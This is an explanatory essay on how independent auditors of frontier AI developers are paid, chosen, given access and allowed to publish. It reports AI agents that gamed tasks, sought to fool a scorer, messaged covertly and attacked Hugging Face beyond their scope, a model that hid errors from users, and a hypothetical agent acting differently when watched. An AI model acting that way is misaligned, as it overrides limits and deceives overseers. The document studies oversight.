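A narrow conclusion, like a compliance audit against a weak framework, could hold a developer to too low a standard if its tests were so easy that a model could hardly fail them. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let auditors define their own metrics and criteria rather than only validate the approach a company has already chosen. An auditor's opinion on the tests should at least describe what the tests left out.

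Narrow attestations would probably satisfy the White House Accord, whose external auditor assesses whether controls work, and much of Illinois's compliance audit. They would not be enough under the FRONTIER Act, because a licensed verifier would need to make a judgment about risk that goes beyond its test results. The verifier could reasonably offer that judgment as an expert opinion with the uncertainty stated, but it shouldn't present it as something it had verified.

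### Two conclusions about Agent M

Suppose the auditor has finished its work on version 4.2. The developer's 1,000 tests contained no breach, but the agent's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 900 of them. The auditor also examined 3,000 customer sessions and staged 300 forbidden actions. It could sign the following:

> In our opinion, the developer ran the 1,000 tests as its safety report describes and reported all the results. In 900 of them, Agent M's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, so we have given those results little weight. We found no action outside the customer's written list in a random sample of 3,000 logged customer sessions from July to September 2026. This supports a breach rate below 0.1% in logged sessions during that period, at 95% confidence. The alarm detected all 300 forbidden actions we staged. We give no opinion on whether Agent M is aligned, or on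 its behaviour in situations our samples did not include.

The developer might prefer this version:

> In our opinion, Agent M, version 4.2, is aligned with its users' intentions. It has no hidden objectives and does not act outside its authorised scope, whether or not it believes anyone is watching.

The same evidence doesn't support any sentence of it. There are no agreed criteria for "aligned", and both copies of Agent M could have produced the test results. The customer sessions are good evidence about ordinary work in one quarter, but a breach rate below 0.1% could still mean dozens of breaches in 100,000 sessions. The statement about what the agent does when it believes nobody is watching rests mainly on the 100 tests in which it didn't mention a test, and those results are compatible with a breach rate of 3%.

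## Whether an auditor paid by the developer can be independent

Under most current and proposed schemes, the developer that would prefer the broader opinion on Agent M also chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. Even an honest auditor could lean a little towards the client each time it makes a judgement, such as whether an odd login counts as a breach or whether a sample is large enough.

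### What honesty costs

Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million a year from the developer and expects to keep the account for another five years. It finds breaches that the developer's statement omits. If an adverse report raises the chance of losing the account by 50 percentage points, honesty costs the firm about $5 million in expected fees:

0.5 × $2 million × 5 = $5 million

A false clean report costs the firm something only if somebody exposes it. If that happens one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $50 million before honesty becomes the cheaper choice. The penalty includes fines, damages and business lost from other clients. In general, money favours honesty when

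E × P > L × F × T

E is the chance of exposure and P is the penalty. L is the increase in the chance of losing the client, F is the yearly income from that client, and T is the number of years at stake.

The example overstates what the firm would lose, because it counts fees rather than profit. If the firm keeps a fifth of its fees after costs, being honest would cost it $1 million, and a $10 million penalty would be enough to deter dishonesty. But the non-profit auditor in the earlier liability example has assets of $5 million, so it couldn't pay even that penalty.

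Each row of the table changes one term and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change | Term affected | Cost of honesty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $5m | $50m |
| An outside body picks the auditor, and the developer can't dismiss it | L falls to zero | $0 | $0 |
| The auditor must leave two years after this report | T falls to 2 | $2m | $20m |
| Repeat checks expose half of all false reports | E rises to 50% | $5m | $10m |
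| The firm also sells the developer $10m a year of consulting | F rises to $12m | $30m | $300m |

Paying auditors from a common pool changes nothing if the developer still picks the auditor, because it can pick a different one next year. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't directly change any term either, though it may raise E by leading readers to look harder.

The formula also leaves out what the individual auditor might gain. If a gentle report raised a lead auditor's chance of getting a job at the developer by 10 percentage points, and the job paid $2 million more over several years, the gentle report would be worth $200,000 on average to that person, even if the firm gained nothing. A cooling-off period between auditing a developer and working for it would reduce this temptation.

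### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on several of these remedies comes from environmental auditing in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

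The existing system had strict rules. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But the regulator thought the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors probably had not taken all the measurements.

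For about half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which didn't compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
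- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Average pollution from the reformed plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

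Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports under the two systems and still found the difference. The reform therefore changed how existing auditors behaved and didn't depend on finding more honest ones. This counts against a view in psychology that auditors deeply involved with their clients can't be impartial, whatever their incentives.

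The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without repeat visits, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements might skip them. In the formula, P was large under Gujarat's old rules but had little effect because E was close to zero.

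Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and frontier AI differs in important ways. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, so the researchers had plenty of auditors to assign. If only three firms were qualified to audit six AI developers, a conflict of interest at one or two of them could leave no real choice. An assigned auditor might also hope to sell the same developer voluntary tests later, so L would not fall to zero. A regulator in Gujarat could notice a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, but a handful of AI developers would produce too few results to show such a pattern.

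Repeat checks might work better for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions change between visits, but a second team could rerun Agent M's tests on a stored copy of version 4.2 and reread the same 3,000 customer sessions. The auditor's opinion on whether a safety case is sound would be harder to check, since two honest experts could disagree.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Since the 1970s, the main agencies have mostly charged the companies that issue bonds, while investors rely on the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, an issuer could approach several agencies and use the most favourable rating. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating this mistake.

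The commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating. Fees weren't the only reason the ratings were too high. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite help separate bias from bad forecasting. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by pools of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business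 at stake, as the formula would predict.

This market resembles frontier AI more closely than Gujarat's does, because three agencies issued most of the ratings and a fairly small group of banks arranged most of the mortgage securities. But investors eventually found out which ratings were wrong, because borrowers stopped paying. An AI auditor's mistake about a model's hidden tendency might not become visible for years, or the first sign of it might be a catastrophe.

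In 2008, in response to the crisis, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an issuer would owe them money even if it disliked the result. But an agency that displeased an issuer could still lose its next contract. The FRONTIER Act's ban on fees that depend on the result has the same weakness.

### Arthur Andersen and the consulting fees

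Enron, an energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, about $25 million for auditing its accounts and the rest for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

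Replacing $2 million a year with $52 million in the formula gives a cost of honesty of $130 million and a necessary penalty of $1.3 billion. Andersen had worldwide revenue of about $9 billion a year, so losing the whole firm was a much larger penalty, and it still wasn't enough. One likely reason is that the partners who handled the account had far more to lose from Enron's departure than most of their colleagues. An AI audit firm with many other clients could have the same problem if the career of the person signing the report depended on one developer.

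The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, which reduces how much they can earn from each client. The lead partner must hand over the account after five years, and a firm must wait a year before auditing a company whose new finance chief came from the firm's audit team. A committee of the company's independent directors, instead of its management, now hires and pays the auditor, but this means the company still chooses and funds its own auditor.

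Researchers have disagreed about whether auditors who sold more consulting were generally more lenient, so the Enron case alone can't establish how much the ban helps. The reasoning behind the ban carries over easily to AI, because it doesn't depend on how many clients an auditor has. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture, which owns Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also has an agreement with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by businesses. The two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't address the possible conflict. A ban that covered only consulting sold to the developer could miss this arrangement, because Accenture's money may come from customers it helps to adopt Anthropic's products.

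The White House Accord's board committees could hire the auditors, as audit committees do under Sarbanes-Oxley. But under the December deadlines the companies may hire the auditors a month before the committees meet, so managers will probably choose the first auditors unless existing boards intervene.

### Pressure on AI evaluators

AI evaluators describe a milder version of the same pressure. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want the companies to keep working with them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard the same worry from evaluators and asks what they avoid saying as a result.

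These accounts don't show that anyone has changed a finding. Nobody has systematically repeated AI evaluators' work the way the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat, so nobody knows how often evaluators soften their reports.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators tended to work for several developers, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. Their funding came mostly from a small set of charities, companies and governments.

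The evaluators disagree about whether to charge developers. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses pay that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and bars staff from work on companies in which they have a financial interest. FAR.AI also charges, "to avoid subsidizing private actors", according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. They have a point, since it seems odd for charities to pay for safety checks on companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

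METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies, such as the $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided for the Hugging Face investigation. METR used those credits to run an OpenAI model, which raises a separate question about relying on a developer's own product to investigate that developer. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledges that receiving free computing and access to unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies."

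Brundage's institute, AVERI, refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free credits from six AI and cloud companies, MINT Research reports. By January it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for two years of work, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). It has also taken donations from current and former employees below executive level. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may well be right, but employees of AI companies often own shares in them, so a harsh audit could cost a donor money. AVERI mainly promotes auditing and develops standards, which makes the conflict less direct than it would be for METR.

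Many evaluators also used to work for the companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI for three years until 2022. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers.

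Having worked for a developer doesn't always make an evaluator lenient. Barnes told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. Someone who hopes to join a developer has a clearer reason to please it than someone who left after an argument.

### Auditors who take no fee

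An evaluator that takes no fee can still lose its access. METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude was an extreme case. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and that nobody should say it had "audited" either model.

Access to unreleased models can be worth as much to an auditor as a fee. Suppose donors give a non-profit $3 million a year and would stop if it could no longer test these models. With the other figures from the first example, an adverse report would cost it $7.5 million in expected donations, more than the paid audit firm would lose. The non-profit's staff may care more about safety than money, but they may also tell themselves that keeping access does more good than one harsh sentence in a report.

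Dependence on access also affects the conditions evaluators accept. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before release. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and in the end got four business days. If it had refused these terms, it might have learned nothing about the model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, says the companies have "all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

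METR's recent work offers some evidence against the pessimistic view, because it shows that an evaluator doesn't always lose access after a critical report. METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in June, and OpenAI still let METR's investigators onto its premises two months later. But by then OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and OpenAI needed an investigator whom outsiders would believe. An evaluator has less bargaining power before a routine release.

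Refusing fees therefore removes only one way a developer can punish an evaluator. A legal right of access would remove another, for both paid auditors and non-profits, but it wouldn't help much if the developer could still choose which auditor used it.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Illinois will make audits compulsory in 2028 but let developers choose their auditors. The act, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires a developer to "annually retain a third party". The FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose, from among licensed verifiers. California's AB 1405 sets independence standards for auditors but doesn't create a way to assign them.

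Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, so that no developer pays its own evaluator directly. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. MINT Research reports that Brundage has also raised pooled industry funding, along with a possible rule that "auditees can pay but not select". That rule would address the larger problem, which is the developer's power to replace a strict auditor.

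If six developers each paid $2 million a year into the pool, it would have $12 million for audits, but the auditors' independence would depend partly on how the pool was designed. If the payments were voluntary, a developer that disliked its report could stop contributing. If the developers' representatives ran the pool, they could favour auditors who were easy on everyone. A compulsory levy, with an outside body running the pool, would avoid both problems but would need a law.

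California is considering the strongest version, in which officials assign evaluations to auditors. The experts advising Governor Newsom recommended in November that the state consider this, CalMatters reports. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he doesn't mention assigning auditors in his published statement.

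Similar proposals have been hard to enact. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities. Congress replaced the plan with a study in the final law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, never adopted the plan. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted in any industry that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

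Developers could object that officials might assign a politically friendly auditor, or one without the right skills. The first worry is reasonable, given how quickly the Trump administration pushed out CAISI's director. Officials could limit their discretion by drawing at random from a list of qualified auditors, with separate lists for specialities such as biosecurity. With very few auditors, the draw might often have only one candidate, but the developer still couldn't reject that candidate for being strict.

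Under a rotation rule, the developer would still choose its auditor, but each auditor could keep the job only for a limited time. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of audit firms when Congress was debating Sarbanes-Oxley, but Congress required only individual partners to rotate. In frontier AI, each new auditor would have to learn the developer's systems and see its secrets. If three auditors each served three years in turn, the first could return in the tenth year, so it would still have some reason to leave on good terms with the developer. Rotation would do more good once there are more auditors.

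The case for cooling-off periods is strongest for lead auditors who want to join a developer, because the hope of a job could influence a report they haven't yet signed. A long ban on former developer staff would do more damage in a field with only a few dozen organisations. Barring them only from audits of their old employer would lose fewer skilled people.

Disclosure takes little effort and already happens, and the signatories of the evaluators' letter want more of it. A reader who knows that METR relies on free credits, or that SecureBio had four days instead of 20, can give a report less weight. But the reader can't tell which sentences a more independent evaluator would have written differently, and learns about the conflict only if the contract allows the evaluator to publish.

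## What auditors may see and what they may publish

A developer can open all its records to an evaluator but forbid it to publish anything, or let it publish freely but only allow it to send questions to the model. Readers need to know the terms of both access and publication to judge how much a report is worth.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Suppose Agent M, the coding agent from the earlier examples, has picked up a habit of collecting stray passwords. An evaluator with query access can run the planted-password test, but sees only the agent's answers and actions. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The evaluator learns more if it can also read Agent M's raw reasoning, where the agent might write that it is leaving the password alone because somebody could be watching. The companies taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February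 to March 2026)* provided raw reasoning for their most capable internal models.

If the agent suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down, an evaluator with access to the model's internals can look there for signs of the suspicion.

Training records can show where the habit came from. If training rewarded Agent M for finishing tasks with borrowed passwords, the reward data would show it, and copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints) would show roughly when the habit began. These records can also reveal behaviour that a test of the finished model would probably miss. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* cites OpenAI's published finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

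Evaluators can learn from interviews which records exist and what they mean. An engineer might mention that Agent M's alarm was off for a weekend in August, and the evaluator would then know which logs to request. Employees "tell you what you're missing," says Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

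Internal messages record what employees told one another before they knew an evaluator would ask. If a manager wrote that the team should release version 4.2 now and fix the alarm later, an interview might never reveal it. Messages also contain a lot of private conversation, which gives a company a legitimate reason to restrict access to them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw. Its builders estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

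OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same store of software packages. Some discovered they could leave messages by creating folders in it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for information about the scorer in order to fool it. As far as investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built such a scorer. On 10 July one agent found working login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets to the company's servers, became able to run their own code there, and moved further into its systems. About 700 agents joined the attack, although their written reasoning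 shows that they recognised it as out of scope.

This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, and the company invited them back twice in August. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them file fragments, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

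The extra time and data let the investigators correct a mistake. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the agents' messages, and they had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that the agent who usually went by it had handed out hundreds of assignments. If OpenAI had limited them to two days, they would probably have misdescribed one of the main organisers.

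One researcher also mentioned in an interview that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which the transcripts might not have shown. This training could explain why so many of the agents acted on requests from the message board. The investigators couldn't follow this up, because they had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, and how the behaviour arose in training was not one of them. The agreement also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned repairs were adequate. According to The Decoder, METR had recently asked for investigations of serious incidents to go further and establish the motives behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

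OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators could not send questions to the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for datasets and rely on OpenAI to supply them.

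Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far more than three people could read. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used up the $400,000 in free credits. Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it lied to them. It also made ordinary mistakes that they did not catch for some time. The Next Web reports that Greenblatt called the result a "slop-vestigation". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

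These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. To test whether their data was complete, the investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their writers. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, so their findings about the scale of the attack are fairly reliable. Their explanations of why individual agents joined are less reliable, because they depend more on which excerpts Sol chose and how it summarized the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, though the investigators found only small, obvious trials of the technique.

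### What OpenAI let the investigators print

The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Their private report to the company had more than 100 quotations. OpenAI also cut some context about how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property.

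The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. This is good practice and takes one sentence. Readers still have to accept the investigators' judgement of what was important, but they know it wasn't OpenAI's.

Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledge in a footnote that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A list of redactions would not reveal that influence.

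### Two pledges in September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the advance of AI models and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow Anthropic, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

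The negotiations that followed were about publication as much as access. Both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. On 14 October METR proposed terms for developers to accept. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists the terms as private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and the limits of access.

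### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangements the next day. It is developing three tiers, which CNA describes:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report.
- Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these in public.
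- Evaluators in the top tier work almost like employees and have similar publication rights to the middle tier. METR is the only organisation that Anthropic has named in it.

Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Clubic adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing the redacted text. When METR first worked on Claude, it had no right to share its findings with outsiders.

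The main practical objection is that the team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs writes that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that an employee's access brings. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow methods developed over decades. Another difference is that a regulator sends those examiners and the bank can't decline them.

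### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in a post titled *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of it, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises what each organisation will do:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. It will assess four claims, among them that training did not encourage such behaviour and that no model has attempted it during internal use.
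- METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access. A further test of OpenAI's monitoring has preliminary agreement.
- Transluce will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models after their main training, and look for gaps and possible improvements.
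- Goodfire, which specialises in models' internal workings, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. In ISO/IEC's terms, the work may be a first-party check, depending on how much OpenAI directs it.

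The assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI gives Apollo access only for the agreed claims and for particular models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because the information is unflattering.

Access to people is much narrower. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

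Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

The rule on what employees say is stricter. Suppose Agent M's developer had the same agreement, and the engineer told Apollo about the weekend when the alarm was off. Apollo could publish this if it found independent proof, such as a gap in the alarm's records, or if the developer formally confirmed it. If the developer declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, and a formal statement is better evidence than an informal remark. But to get that statement Apollo must ask the company about the alarm, and if only three engineers knew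 it had been off, the company could probably guess who had talked.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models working against their developers |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees, and others once OpenAI knows |
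| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions |
| The evaluator's remedy | Can dispute a redaction publicly | Can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme because the company started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He is right about the pledge, because employees can normally share information with each other without clearance. OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which calls for much less than Altman did. METR's assignment is the strongest point in OpenAI's favour, because a team that chooses where to look in a training run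 can find problems that nobody at the company thought to ask about.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Approved lists matter more when employees are already nervous about talking to outsiders. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he adds. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

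Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI gives a different account in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described. It also says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and will continue to forgive good-faith mistakes. It has not published the details because it generally treats employment matters as private.

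Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have released. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to investigators has many chances to break a confidentiality rule. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That has not happened. OpenAI included METR among the assessors it announced five weeks later. The researchers also feared that colleagues would stop speaking freely, which is harder to check and would directly affect Apollo's interviews. A written rule on what employees may tell an embedded evaluator would help both sides, because employees would know what they could safely say and a company that dismissed someone could cite the relevant clause.

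### Reasons for keeping things back

Developers give four main reasons for limiting what evaluators may see and publish: trade secrets, customer data, dangerous knowledge and legal privilege. Most of these are better reasons to restrict what an evaluator publishes than what it sees.

**Trade secrets** cause the most trouble. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. The worry is reasonable, and evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. The METR team at Anthropic does not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR (2026) also describes automatic alerts for unusual activity on its own systems and security tests at least once a year.

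But the details that OpenAI cut about its research model may also have been evidence of risk, because the model's training could help explain why it broke the rules so persistently. The investigators could at least tell readers what kind of information was missing. If OpenAI had never shown them the details, they might not have known that anything was missing.

**Customer data** deserves protection because customers never agreed to let an evaluator read their files. But Anthropic's rule has a serious drawback, because it prevents METR from doing the audits of real sessions described earlier. A developer could ask some customers for permission, or have its own staff remove names and passwords from a random sample of sessions. The evaluator should draw that sample so that the developer can't leave out the bad sessions.

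If SecureBio found a question that reliably got a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, publishing the question could help an attacker. A sensible report would leave it out but state that the safeguard failed, how often it failed and whether the developer had fixed it. **Dangerous knowledge** is a good reason to redact a method, but it seldom justifies hiding the result. SecureBio's current terms are stricter, because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything. Anthropic says it will consider broader publication rights after the review.

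**Legal privilege** protects what a company and its lawyers tell each other. In the United States, a company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders may lose the right to keep that advice out of court, so a developer facing a lawsuit like California's has a strong reason not to show it to auditors. A dishonest developer could abuse privilege by running every incident investigation through its lawyers. However, privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an evaluator who can't read the lawyers' memo about the alarm can still ask for the alarm's logs.

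Evaluators have good arguments for openness. When a report includes evidence, other experts can find mistakes that they couldn't find from the conclusion alone. Customers and legislators can also act on a finding that the developer would rather ignore. But strict demands may lead companies to share less, a risk Wijk and colleagues felt while drafting. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, participating companies received private reports and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR gave up a good deal of control, but in return it could examine several rivals' internal models in a single exercise. As long as access is voluntary, evaluators will have to make trades like this.

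Anthropic's fixed categories for redactions, combined with a right to object, seem the best compromise available without a law. The company can protect real secrets, but it has to name the category it is relying on when it redacts. An unjustified redaction may also attract more attention than the removed text would have.

### What METR's reviews have changed at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports began a year before the embedded programmes and provide some evidence of what access achieves. The first, from October 2025, examined a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. According to METR (2025), METR asked for more and received internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees, and both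 Anthropic's report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

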